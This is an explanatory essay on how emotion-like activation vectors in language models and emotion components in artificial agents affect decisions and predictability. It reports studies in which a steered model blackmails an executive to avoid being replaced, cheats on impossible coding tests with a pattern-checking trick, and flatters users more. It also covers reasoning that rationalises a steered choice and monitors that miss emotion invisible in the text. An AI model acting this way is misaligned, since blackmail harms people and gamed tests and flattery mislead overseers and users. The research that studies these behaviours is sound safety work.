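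## Experiments on emotion representations in language models

Nobody designed an emotion component for the language models behind chatbots, so researchers can study these models to see whether one forms without being designed. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. Representing emotions helps with this task because an angry customer and a satisfied one write different letters. Developers then train the network to respond as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. At neither stage do they instruct it to keep emotion separate from reasoning.

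### Finding an emotion and turning it up

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. For example, activations lie further along the direction for fear when the text is more frightening.

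Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. Their method has four steps:

1. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The instructions forbade it to name the emotion, so the characters had to show it through what they did, said and thought.
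2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one. They started at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the results over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They removed the main directions in which activations vary across unemotional conversations, to filter out differences that have nothing to do with emotion.

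This leaves one vector for each emotion. Suppose a toy network has only two activations per token. If they average (5, 3) in stories about desperation and (2, 3) across stories about all the emotions, the "desperate" vector is (3, 0). To measure desperation in a new text, a researcher checks how far the activations extend in that direction. To steer the network, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the activations as the network runs. At a steering strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. If the typical length is 20, a strength of +0.05 adds 1 to the first activation, and −0.05 subtracts 1.

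The vectors respond to a text's meaning as well as its wording. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 but kept the user's cheerful words the same, the "terrified" vector became more active, especially just before the model's reply.

The vectors also influence what the model says it prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people. They summarised the choices with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have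 lower ones (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities had equal ratings, the model would then choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". This looks like a perturbation, since the vector shifts how the model values each option but other considerations still affect the choice.

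These emotion representations seem to come mostly from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the pretrained model and found broadly similar patterns. Just before the assistant's replies, post-training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "spiteful" less active.

### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it, that an executive, Kyle, is in charge of the replacement, and that Kyle is having an affair. In the coding tests, the model must write programs that pass a set of checks, but no honest solution can pass them all. Passing the checks with a trick that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking.

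One coding task is to write a program that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the programming language's built-in function. The lists in the tests happen to rise in equal steps, so a formula gives their totals almost instantly. In one run, the model wrote a program that checked only ten entries and, if they fitted the pattern, applied the formula to the whole list. The program passed the tests but would give a wrong total for a list that broke the pattern later.

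| Steering | Blackmail in the scenario above | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added (+0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" reduced (−0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added (+0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" reduced (−0.05) | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as "calm" increased over the same range.

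The blackmail figures come from an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues used it because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test, and never blackmails Kyle. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, adds that the company did not release this snapshot and that the released model rarely behaves this way. The 72% is therefore evidence of how strongly a vector can affect a network's choices, but not of how often a model in ordinary use would blackmail anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues mention the early snapshot only in connection with blackmail, so the coding results do not seem to share this limitation.

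The vectors were also active without steering. On the list task, activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed and fell after the trick passed the checks. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each fifty times. Versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" activation even before the model began its reply. This is only a correlation, and a more threatening scenario could raise both the activation and the rate of blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that many other processes in the network must contribute to blackmail and cheating.

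### Emotions that restrain and emotions that spoil a plan

Several of the results conflict with the familiar picture in which emotion disturbs behaviour and cool reasoning restrains it, although the results for desperation fit it. Reducing the "nervous" vector, for example, made blackmail more frequent. The unsteered model usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail, even when it went ahead. With less nervousness, it wrote confidently, expressed few moral reservations and listed reasons why blackmail was "ethically justified". Nervousness had apparently helped restrain the model. Similarly, Koenigs and colleagues' patients, whose emotional reactions were weaker, endorsed more harm in moral dilemmas.

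Steering the model slightly toward anger (+0.025) increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it. At +0.1 the model revealed the affair to the whole company, so it had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Strong steering against calm often had the same result. These runs don't count as blackmail, so a falling blackmail rate can hide behaviour that is just as bad or worse. Anger seems to give the model a motive for a plan when it is mild, and to destroy the plan when it is strong. Loewenstein described a similar change in people as hunger, pain or anger becomes more intense.

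Whether the emotion was pleasant also made little difference, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A builder could not make the model safe just by adding "calm", because although this prevented blackmail and cheating, it made the model more likely to flatter users. In Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, adding "happy" or "loving" also increased flattery. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with more of the "loving" vector, it told the user that their art connected past, present and future. Reducing any of the three emotions made the model harsher.

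Desperation could also change behaviour without showing in the text. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced "calm" on the list task, the model's output included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added "desperate" instead, the model cheated just as often, but the reasoning in the example they give is methodical and shows no sign of emotion, so someone who read only that reasoning would have taken the cheating for a calmly planned shortcut.

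### Is there a separate emotion component?

The evidence is mixed on the test of separate criteria. Steering with the vectors changes which activities the model prefers, so they do more than detect things. But the robot's fear component rated crossing and turning back in the opposite order from the planner, and there is no clear equivalent in the language model. The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors mostly agree with the preferences the model already expresses, so they could be part of a single valuation process, as in Shenhav's account, rather than a separate one.

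The vectors are weaker evidence that the assistant has an emotional state of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If the assistant writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors represent the character's fear for as long as it is relevant. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and people in stories. The model has a second set for the emotions of the other speaker in a conversation, but neither set is specific to the assistant.

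Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had in a dialogue, including when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. However, on ordinary documents the classifier responded most to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

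A language model can behave consistently without a lasting emotional state because it can work out the relevant emotion again from the earlier text. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that a lasting state could exist in a form their methods would miss. If there isn't one, the model's closest equivalent to Borotschnig's stored episodes is the text of the conversation, which its reasoning also uses.

Adding the "desperate" vector on the list task comes close to passing the test of separate change, which requires altering emotion without altering reasoning. The model could still interpret the problem and identify the right formula, but its choice about whether to use the formula changed. Strong anger, however, disrupted planning, and reducing calm changed the reasoning throughout. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so an emotion that affects one sentence can affect all the reasoning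 that follows. Because emotion and reasoning interact often and sometimes strongly, the system is at best nearly decomposable, in Simon's terms, when the steering is weak. An engineer can adjust an emotion vector without retraining the network, but cannot count on the reasoning staying the same.

### Does reasoning resist an induced emotion?

Many language models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that this reasoning made models' choices more rational, but also more sensitive to emotional steering. If the reasoning worked like the robot's planner, it ought to have made the models harder to sway.

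The experiments measured rationality by how often a model's choices satisfied four axioms of expected utility theory, including the independence axiom. For example, a model should give the same answer when the two options swap places, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should not prefer C to A. Models from several families satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before choosing. Most of the detailed experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. When it reasoned without any induced emotion, its choices came close to maximizing expected value.

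Tak and colleagues then induced emotions in two ways. They either prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling an emotion such as fear, or injected the emotion by adding a vector to the model's activations, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. They call the results "thinking about emotion" and "emotional thinking", respectively. A model prompted with fear reasons in a neutral tone about what a frightened person would choose. A model injected with fear isn't told to pretend, but phrases such as "I'm shaking" appear in its reasoning about money.

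An emotion could affect an agent's choices by making them incoherent, so that they no longer fit any stable set of preferences, or by giving the agent different but equally consistent preferences. Both methods lowered the rationality scores modestly, and stronger steering lowered them more, so there was some loss of coherence. To study changes in preference, Tak and colleagues fitted this formula to the model's choices between a gamble and a sure sum:

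probability of gambling = 1 / (1 + e^−(τ × D + b))

D is the gamble's average value minus the sure sum, τ is how sensitive the model is to that difference, and b is its general leaning towards gambling, or away from it if b is negative.

Suppose τ is 1 and b is 0. An agent with these values accepts a gamble worth $5 more than the sure sum about 99% of the time. If fear lowers b to −7, the agent accepts it only 12% of the time, but it still accepts a gamble worth $10 more 95% of the time. It has become cautious and wants about $7 extra before it will take a risk. If fear instead lowers τ to 0.1 and b to −4, the agent accepts the two gambles 3% and 5% of the time, so it almost ignores how good they are. (These values are invented.)

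With injected fear, Qwen3-4B resembled the cautious agent, gambling less but still responding to the size of the expected gain. With prompted fear, it was closer to the other agent, and even mild fear stopped it from gambling at all. In the terms used for the robot, injected fear acted as a perturbation and prompted fear as an override. The planner was the same in both cases, so whether emotion overrides a planner can depend on how the emotion is introduced.

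Neither injection nor prompting was reliably closer to human behavior. Sadness makes people less averse to gambles with unknown odds. In Qwen3-4B, injected sadness had the same effect, while prompted sadness had the opposite one. But the injected effects were smaller and less reliable, and across all the tasks, the prompted effects more often went in the same direction as in people.

### Checking or rationalising

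Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable because it lets the model rationalise an induced emotion. In their example of a moral choice, option A saves one life for certain, while option B has a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. With prompted fear, the model chose A, reasoning that a frightened person would prefer certainty. With prompted anger, it chose B, reasoning that B saves 3.5 lives on average.

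Caution can't justify choosing A, because even the worst outcome of B saves three lives. The model told to pretend to be afraid calculated the average for B correctly, but then cited the risk of saving nobody, which couldn't happen. However, its reasoning repeatedly refers to the instruction to pretend, so it may have chosen A because it was following that instruction. If models that reason better also follow instructions better, they will be more sensitive to prompted emotions even if reasoning itself is not especially vulnerable to emotion.

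In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) injected emotions into 23 models, ranging from 270 million to 4 billion parameters, as they played games about cooperation, trust, bargaining and bidding. They mainly measured how far this steering moved a choice, as a fraction of the possible range. If a player can return anything from $0 to $10, a change from $5 to $8 is a movement of 0.3. In 18 of the 23 models, the average movement was larger when the model reasoned step by step. In Qwen3 models, longer reasoning was also associated with larger movements and more emotional words.

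Lin and colleagues also steered the models with random vectors, which moved choices about as far as the emotion vectors did. Reasoning increased the effect of the random vectors in 19 of the 23 models, so it made most of the models more sensitive to interference of any kind, not specifically to emotion. The emotion vectors differed in the direction of the change. Lin and colleagues scored each movement as positive if it matched the effect of the same emotion on people, and negative if it went the other way. With reasoning, the average scores for emotion vectors ranged from about 0 to 0.07, depending on the model, while those for random vectors never rose above 0.01. Even 0.07 is small compared with total movements of 0.13 to 0.39, so most of the movement caused by emotion steering did not match the effects of emotion on people.

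Longer reasoning might also amplify any kind of steering simply because the model is steered at more tokens. Tak and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both added the vector at every token, so a model that reasons for 500 tokens is steered about 500 more times than one that reads the question and immediately answers in a word or two. Steering the model only while it reads the question could separate the effect of reasoning from that of the extra steering, and show whether the reasoning corrects the bias or builds on it.

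Some evidence suggests that reasoning can act as a check on emotion. In people, anger tends to increase reliance on stereotypes. Neither prompted nor injected anger reliably did so in Qwen3-4B, and Tak and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was deliberating the whole time. That is plausible, but there could be other causes. Lin and colleagues tried a more direct check, a simple program that scanned the words of a model's reasoning for signs that emotion had affected the decision and sent suspicious cases back for a second round of reflection. This reduced the average movement in all five models tested, but only by about 4% to 9%. It also depends on the emotion being visible in the words, which it was not in Sofroniew and colleagues' example of desperate cheating.

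A model's written reasoning may not determine its answer. Tak and colleagues asked an unsteered model to choose between $20 and $30. The model wrote that an AI has no use for money and that it should therefore reply "Indifferent", but then answered that it preferred the $30. If written reasoning can fail to control the answer when no emotion is involved, it can only weakly restrain an emotional impulse.

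The robot's planner can counteract fear because increasing the fear does not change its forecasts. A language model lacks this protection because steering acts on the same network that writes the reasoning. Reasoning in these models sometimes restrains an emotion and sometimes justifies it. A builder who wanted a dependable check would have to put it in a part of the system that the emotion cannot affect.

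### Emotions in an agent that works in steps

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, built an agent with separate parts, each using a language model. A planner draws up a plan, a decider judges it and picks the final answer, and an executor carries out the steps. Instead of named emotions, they steered along three scales: valence (from unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (from calm to excited) and dominance (from helpless to in control). Each runs from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. They found the features for these scales with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

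They first tested a single model, Qwen3-8B, on logic, coding and mathematics. Performance tended to peak at moderate settings and fall towards both extremes. Mild excitement (+3) raised the success rate by 4.7% relative to neutral, but more excitement did not help further. Safety followed a different pattern. A mildly unpleasant state (−3) reduced the chance of an unsafe response by about half. A strong sense of control (+6) reduced it by about two-thirds, but also produced more generic refusals, which are safe but unhelpful.

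The agent's planner produced the most workable plans at a valence of −3, whereas its decider was most likely to choose the best-supported answer at +3. Emotion affected the executor least, presumably because it mostly operates tools. The agent as a whole succeeded most often with slightly negative valence, slightly raised arousal and a moderate sense of control. No single mood suited every part, so a builder might do better to set the emotions of the planner and the decider separately.

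Sun and colleagues also state that emotional biases build up along an agent's chain of decisions. Their results are consistent with this. The gap between the agent's best and worst success rates across valence settings was 145% of its average, compared with 71% for the single model on logic, coding and mathematics. But the agent was tested on different tasks, and they report success rates for each part and for the whole agent rather than tracking a bias from one step to the next. Errors also compound when the bias stays the same size at every step. If steering lowers the chance of getting each step right from 95% to 90%, the chance of getting ten steps right in a row falls from 60% to 35%. An experimenter could test whether a bias grows by steering only the planner and measuring the effect on the unsteered steps that follow.

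### Objections to the steering experiments

Researchers could use the same method to extract a vector for almost anything. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably work for hunger or physical soreness, which a language model cannot have. They also find it unsurprising that the vectors for similar emotions resemble each other, since even simple models of word meaning might show that. The existence of a "desperate" vector is therefore no evidence of an emotion component, and any such evidence has to come from the vector's effects.

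Adding "desperate" raised blackmail and cheating, subtracting it lowered both, and "calm" did the reverse. Any sufficiently strong push will do something, as Lin and colleagues' random vectors showed, but a push that merely disrupted the model should have similar effects whether one adds or subtracts it, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain these results. As a control, Sun and colleagues replaced the emotion features with random ones on a set of logic problems, and the variation in performance fell by about 71%. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' result, because random pushes can change many individual answers, some for better and some for worse, without changing the average much.

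It is harder to be sure that the labels are right. The "desperate" vector makes "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, as well as words for desperation. Steering with it might give the model a motive, or it might act more like a false belief that time is short and nothing else will work. A planner with that belief could choose blackmail without any emotion component. Tak and colleagues had a similar problem with anger. Injecting it made Qwen3-4B more generous to people on welfare, whereas angry people give less. They suspect that their vector combined anger at a person with moral outrage. Lin and colleagues checked their vectors by asking steered models to name their emotion. Steering a single layer with "fear" rarely made "fear" the most likely answer, even at high strength. Their main experiments steered many layers at once, which may work better, but the check gives little reason to trust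 the fear label.

Steering may also push a model into states it would never reach by itself. In one example, Tak and colleagues injected fear into Qwen3-8B at the top of the range they had found to work best, and asked it to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model repeated itself, lost track of the question, and at one point turned the word "Indifferent" into "Ind frightened". It eventually chose the $100, but that choice is weak evidence of how fear affects patience.

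Sofroniew and colleagues used fairly weak steering for their main results, and the text stayed coherent in the examples they quote at +0.05. But they applied the vector throughout the test, whereas the natural activations rise and fall from one phrase to the next. In effect, steering gave the model the kind of lasting emotional state they had been unable to find in it. Their measurements without steering avoid this problem but cannot establish a cause, so the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than either is alone.

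Some of the findings extend beyond one model. Zou and colleagues had already found emotion directions in language models and used them to change how often a model refused requests. The three other 2026 studies steered models from several companies and changed their decisions. But most of these models are far smaller than the ones in commercial chatbots, and the effects varied a good deal. Steering moved the Gemma models' choices about as much as other models', but almost never in the direction seen in humans. No study gave the smaller models the blackmail test or the impossible coding tasks, so these studies support the general method but do not replicate Sofroniew and colleagues' most striking results.

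## How an emotion component affects predictability

Whether an emotion component makes an agent harder to predict depends on who is predicting it. Suppose the rescue robot's planner favours crossing the same bridge every morning, but a lingering fear turns the robot back on one morning in four. A designer who can read the fear level and knows how it affects the choice predicts the robot correctly every time. An observer who sees only the robot and the bridge does best by predicting "cross" every morning, which is right 75% of the time. Without the fear component, that prediction would always be right.

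A rival may influence the behaviour he is predicting. A looter who wants to keep the robot away from a warehouse on the far side can shake the deck until it turns back, without needing to read its fear level. He also plans around what he expects the robot to do, so the builder may want him to find it predictable, for instance if he would stay away from a robot that is sure to chase thieves.

Even a designer can have trouble predicting an agent's behaviour over a long period. In Henninger and colleagues' simulated soldiers, emotions affect one another, the soldiers' decisions and the emotions of other soldiers. The researchers considered the resulting behaviour very difficult to work out by analysis, so they ran the agents and observed it. In language models, reading the internal state only partly helps predict what the model will do. Nobody programmed the link between Sofroniew and colleagues'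 "desperate" vector and the model's choices, so an engineer would have to estimate that link from many runs.

### When emotion can only nudge the planner

At the damaged bridge, the planner scores crossing 6 points higher than turning back. Suppose the robot's emotion perturbs this difference, and an observer knows only that the change is equally likely to be anywhere from −9 to +9. The robot turns back only if the change is between −9 and −6, which is 3 points out of a range of 18, so emotion reverses the choice one time in six. If the builder caps the change at 5 in either direction, the difference never falls below 1 and the robot always crosses. The observer can then predict the choice without knowing the robot's emotional state.

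A cap also limits how bad a choice can be when emotion does reverse it. Let V(a) be the planner's value for action a, and s(a) the amount that emotion adds to it, which is never more than e in either direction. The robot takes the action with the highest total. Call that action a, and let b be the action that is best by the planner's values alone. Since the robot chose a,

V(a) + s(a) ≥ V(b) + s(b)

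Rearranging gives

V(b) − V(a) ≤ s(a) − s(b) ≤ 2e

The last step holds because s(a) is at most e and s(b) is at least −e. The left-hand side is what the robot loses, by the planner's measure, when it chooses a instead of b. The robot therefore loses at most 2e in one decision.

Suppose a robot at a bridge scores crossing at 10 and turning back at 4, and fear can change each score by at most e. If e is 3, fear can lower crossing to 7 and raise turning back to 7, which is a tie. If e is smaller, the robot always crosses.

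An observer who knows the planner's values and e can also list every action the robot might take. Suppose the planner assigns 10 to crossing at full speed, 8 to crossing at a crawl and 4 to turning back, and e is 2. Only actions within 4 of the best are possible, so emotion might make the robot crawl but cannot make it turn back.

A builder who weights fear ratings by h can get a similar guarantee from the range of the ratings. If the ratings run from 1 to 8, the robot can lose at most 7h, so keeping the loss below 3 requires an h below about 0.43.

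The bound applies to each decision separately, so the robot could lose up to 20e over ten decisions. It also holds only if emotion affects the choice solely by changing the values. If fear keeps the planner from considering a ford upstream, as in de Sousa's account of attention, the robot may lose far more than 2e. The planner's measure may also be wrong. If the planner has missed a crack and fear turns the robot back, the robot loses 6 by that measure but is actually much better off.

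### Overrides and safe sets

An override has no such bound, because the planner's values don't affect the choice once fear passes the threshold. Suppose the bridge is collapsing behind the robot and its only fear response is to reverse. If going on is worth 10 and reversing is worth −28, the robot loses 38 by reversing. If it is carrying casualties and reversing is worth −100, it still reverses and loses 110. With a capped perturbation, the robot would go on in both cases.

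The same override can be very easy to predict. A designer only has to compare the fear level with the threshold, whereas predicting a perturbation requires the values of all the available actions. An agent can therefore be predictable and still do great harm. An override is hard to predict mainly when the fear level is near the threshold, because a tiny sensor error can then change the action completely.

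A builder can limit the damage by adding a supervisor, a program that restricts the robot to a safe set of actions. Suppose it permits any action that the planner rates within 5 points of the best. At the bridge, it permits crossing at full speed (rated 10) and at a crawl (8), but not turning back (4). When fear passes the threshold, the robot takes the permitted action with the highest fear rating. In the earlier example, crawling had a fear rating of 4 and full speed had 1, so the robot crawls. This loses 2 points on the planner's scale, and the loss could never exceed 5, however strong the fear.

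The drawback is that this supervisor relies on the planner, even though an override is meant to protect the robot when the planner is too slow or mistaken. If the planner has missed a crack, the supervisor will block the retreat that would have saved the robot.

The builder could define the safe set by a separate check, such as a rule against moving onto any section of deck that sags by more than ten centimetres. This rule stops the robot from retreating onto a collapsing section but still lets it retreat from a bridge that has only cracked. The builder can then guarantee only that the robot won't move onto a section that sags too far, so it may still abandon a rescue for no good reason.

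A supervisor also has to check that some safe sequence of steps can follow each step it permits. A step onto the middle of the bridge might be safe now but leave the robot with no permitted move if both ends begin to sag. The emotion component must not be able to change the sensor readings or the limit, or the guarantee will fail when the robot is most afraid.

### Emotions that outlast their causes

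An agent can behave differently in identical situations without any randomness. Suppose a near fall on Monday leaves a robot with a push of 8 towards turning back, which halves each day. The vibration of an ordinary bridge adds 3, and the planner's preference for crossing has a strength of 6. On Tuesday the push is 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot turns back. On Wednesday it is 2 + 3 = 5, so the robot crosses the same bridge with the same sensor readings. Someone who had seen the near fall and knew the rule could have predicted both choices, but the robot would seem erratic to someone who arrived on Tuesday.

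*Emotions and Behavior Regulation in Decision Dilemmas* (2017) uses lingering emotions to explain why people alternate between conflicting goals. For a dieter, each possible meal has a position between 0, the strictest, and 1, the most indulgent. An indulgent meal leaves regret, and a strict one leaves a memory of effort and of pleasure missed. The dieter's emotional balance B is the second feeling minus the first. It determines the next meal, which in turn changes the balance:

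meal = 1/2 + (ρ/4) × B

next B = (1 − λ) × B + 1 − 2 × meal + μ

Here ρ is the strength of the emotions and λ is the fraction that fades between meals. The number μ depends on the menu and is positive when the menu leans towards indulgence. It is 0.16 if the available meals range from 0.4 to 1. The table shows what happens when ρ is 2.4 and the dieter begins with no lingering emotion.

| Fading between meals | Meal 1 | Meal 2 | Meal 3 | Meal 4 | Meal 5 | Meal 6 |
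|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Both dieters face the same menu every day. The dieter with slow-fading emotions soon settles down, but the other swings more and more widely until it alternates permanently between 0.40 and about 0.72.

Substituting the first equation into the second shows why. Each meal reduces the balance by ρ/2 times its current size, or 1.2 times here. If 90% of the balance would otherwise remain, it ends up at −0.3 times its previous size, so the swings shrink. If none would remain, it ends up at −1.2 times its previous size, so each swing is larger than the last. In general, the choices settle down if ρ + 2λ is less than 4, so lasting alternation requires emotions that are strong and fade quickly.

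A slowly fading emotion can make an agent less consistent or steadier, depending on what causes the emotion. In the robot example, an outside event caused the fear, and the robot became inconsistent because the fear faded slowly and prolonged the effect of that single shock. The dieter's emotions come from the dieter's own choices, and slow fading can steady an agent that keeps reacting to its own choices.

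The rate of fading also determines how much history an observer needs. If the emotions fade completely between meals, the last meal is enough to predict the next one. If only 10% of them fade each time, a mistaken guess about the dieter's initial mood still has about a tenth of its original effect after 22 meals. In practice the observer could manage with less history, since a dieter whose emotions fade slowly soon eats much the same meal every day.

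*Emotions and Behavior Regulation in Decision Dilemmas* relates the two patterns to experiments in which some people were consistently ethical or consistently unethical, while others alternated. The model fits both patterns, though people might also alternate for other reasons, such as a belief that one good deed excuses a later lapse.

### Simulated soldiers with emotions

Soldiers who train against simulated opponents can learn to anticipate them. In *Emotional Synthetic Forces*, Henninger, Chown and Jones (2004) describe how a hidden emotional state could prevent this. The agents remain deterministic, but their responses depend on their level of arousal as well as on what is happening around them. An operator can work out why an agent did something by watching its emotional state on a screen that trainees don't have.

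In one test, two agents with different temperaments go through the same events at an observation post. Both report the enemy, then retreat to cover when the enemy sees them. After a partner is shot, the calmer agent reports the injury, while the more excitable one keeps seeking cover. As the shooting continues, the calmer agent retreats to cover and the more excitable one freezes.

To measure predictability, Henninger and colleagues hand-counted the responses available to the prototype in each situation, with and without the emotion model. The emotion model multiplied the number by 3.1 on average. The agents can therefore do more things in the same situation, but the count does not measure how much harder they are to predict. If an agent has three responses and gives one 95% of the time, a trainee who always expects that one will rarely be wrong. It would have been better to ask trainees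 to predict the agents' next actions. A trainee who faced the excitable agent several times might also learn that it freezes under sustained fire, because the events that raise its arousal are mostly visible.

The design can make an agent more predictable in some states. High arousal disables rules the agent has not practised well, so it falls back on its most ingrained behaviour. An agent with risky habits and orders to be cautious will stop following the orders when its arousal is high enough. An opponent who knew this could provoke the agent into taking risks.

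When Henninger and colleagues tested their agents, an agent's arousal was the same whether it was only being shot at or its teammate had also been hit. They investigated and found that only the strongest source of pain counted, and being shot at scored 0.6 while a wounded teammate scored 0.5. They could trace the cause because they had access to every variable. They acknowledge that they did not show that the emotional agents were more realistic or improved training.

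### Anger as a commitment

An agent sometimes benefits when a rival can predict that it will act against its own interests. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed commitments of this kind. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) explains his argument with examples such as a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows the army cannot retreat. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that emotions can work in the same way.

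Suppose the robot is carrying supplies worth 6 that a looter could take. If it chased him, it would recover supplies worth 2 but use up time worth 5. The chase would also lead the police to the looter, who would pay a fine of 8. The robot's anger component adds 4 to the value of chasing a thief.

| After a theft | Robot lets him go | Robot chases him |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's material result | −6 | −9 |
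| Robot's valuation, including anger | −6 | −5 |
| Looter's result | +6 | −4 |

A robot with only a planner lets a looter go, because chasing him would increase its loss from 6 to 9. The looter can work this out, so he robs it. A robot that also has an anger component will chase him if anger adds more than 3 to the value of chasing. If the looter knows this, he leaves the robot alone and it loses nothing.

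By the planner's measure, chasing is a mistake, with a value 3 lower than not chasing. The 2e bound correctly limits the size of such mistakes in a given situation, but here the robot's known tendency to chase changes which situations it encounters.

The same argument applies to promises. Prospect describes Schelling's example of a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but once free she would lose nothing by breaking the promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could report the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess. Frank's theory offers another solution. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, guilt can make people keep a bargain even when they would gain by cheating. The kidnapper would still have to believe that his victim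 would feel guilty about betraying him.

In *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2002) analyse a game in which one player can trust another. If the first player does not trust the second, both get 0. If the second player repays the trust, both get 1. If he betrays it, he gets 2 and the first player gets −1, but the first player can then take revenge. The first player loses c for each unit of harm he inflicts, and his desire for revenge has strength v. In their model, he inflicts harm of v/c and loses v in total.

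If c is 0.5 and v is 0.6, the harm is 1.2. A second player who betrays the first ends up with 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, which is less than the 1 he would get for repaying her trust. He therefore cooperates, and she can safely trust him. If she had no desire for revenge, he would betray her, so she would not trust him and both would get 0.

Anger can also make behaviour depend on what someone expected to happen. In the model that Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, test, one player can share $20 by taking $7 and leaving $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. The other can accept the $3 or punish the grabber, which leaves both with nothing. Frustration is the amount by which the best available outcome falls short of the expected one. The value of accepting is

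3 − θ × frustration × 17

where θ measures how readily the player turns frustration into anger, and punishing has a value of 0. Suppose θ is 0.02. A player who expected $13 has a frustration of 13 − 3 = 10, so accepting is worth 3 − 3.4 = −0.4 and the player punishes. A player with the same θ who expected a grab has no frustration and accepts the $3.

Two outcomes are therefore stable. If both players expect sharing, the threat of anger sustains it, and if both expect grabbing, nobody gets angry. Players who cared only about money would have a single stable outcome, in which one grabs and the other accepts. Even a rival who knows θ exactly cannot predict which outcome will occur without knowing what the other player expects.

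A threat can settle the matter by changing those expectations. If the second player threatens to punish a grab and both players believe the threat will work, a grab comes as a frustrating surprise, which makes the second player want to punish it. Dufwenberg and colleagues report that threats in their experiment changed beliefs, deterred players from taking advantage and increased costly punishment. Under standard theory, these threats should have had no effect because they cost nothing to send.

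### Fake anger, feuds and other ways to commit

An agent that can convincingly pretend to be angry gets the protection of anger without having to take revenge. In an experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, participants decided how to split a dollar with a partner, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The partner first demanded either 50% or 70%, and appeared in a short video with an angry or neutral face. Anger raised the average offer when the demand was 70%, but not when it was 50%. This fits the theory, since a demand for half is believable without anger. But the partner was an actress sending a prepared message, so the experiment also shows that people can respond to anger even when nobody is committed to acting on it.

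Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war. Collins discusses this strategy, which Nixon called the "Madman Theory", alongside anger in *Emotions*. If such pretences become common, rivals have reason to ignore displays of anger, including sincere ones. A robot can easily put a scowl on a screen, so the looter should examine its record or its code instead. He gains 6 if he isn't chased and loses 4 if he is, so he is deterred only if he thinks the chance of a chase is at least 60%. At 60%, his expected gain (0.4 × 6 = 2.4) equals his expected loss (0.6 × 4 = 2.4).

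Whether angry agents can survive among calm ones also depends on how well others can identify them. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, found that players who reciprocate kindness and unkindness lose to selfish players in evolutionary competition unless they are good enough at detecting the selfish players. In Friedman and Singh's model, vengeful people do well if others can recognise them. Otherwise, they harm themselves by taking revenge and deter nobody. The model has two long-run outcomes: either vengeful and calm people coexist and cooperate, or only calm people remain and nobody trusts anyone.

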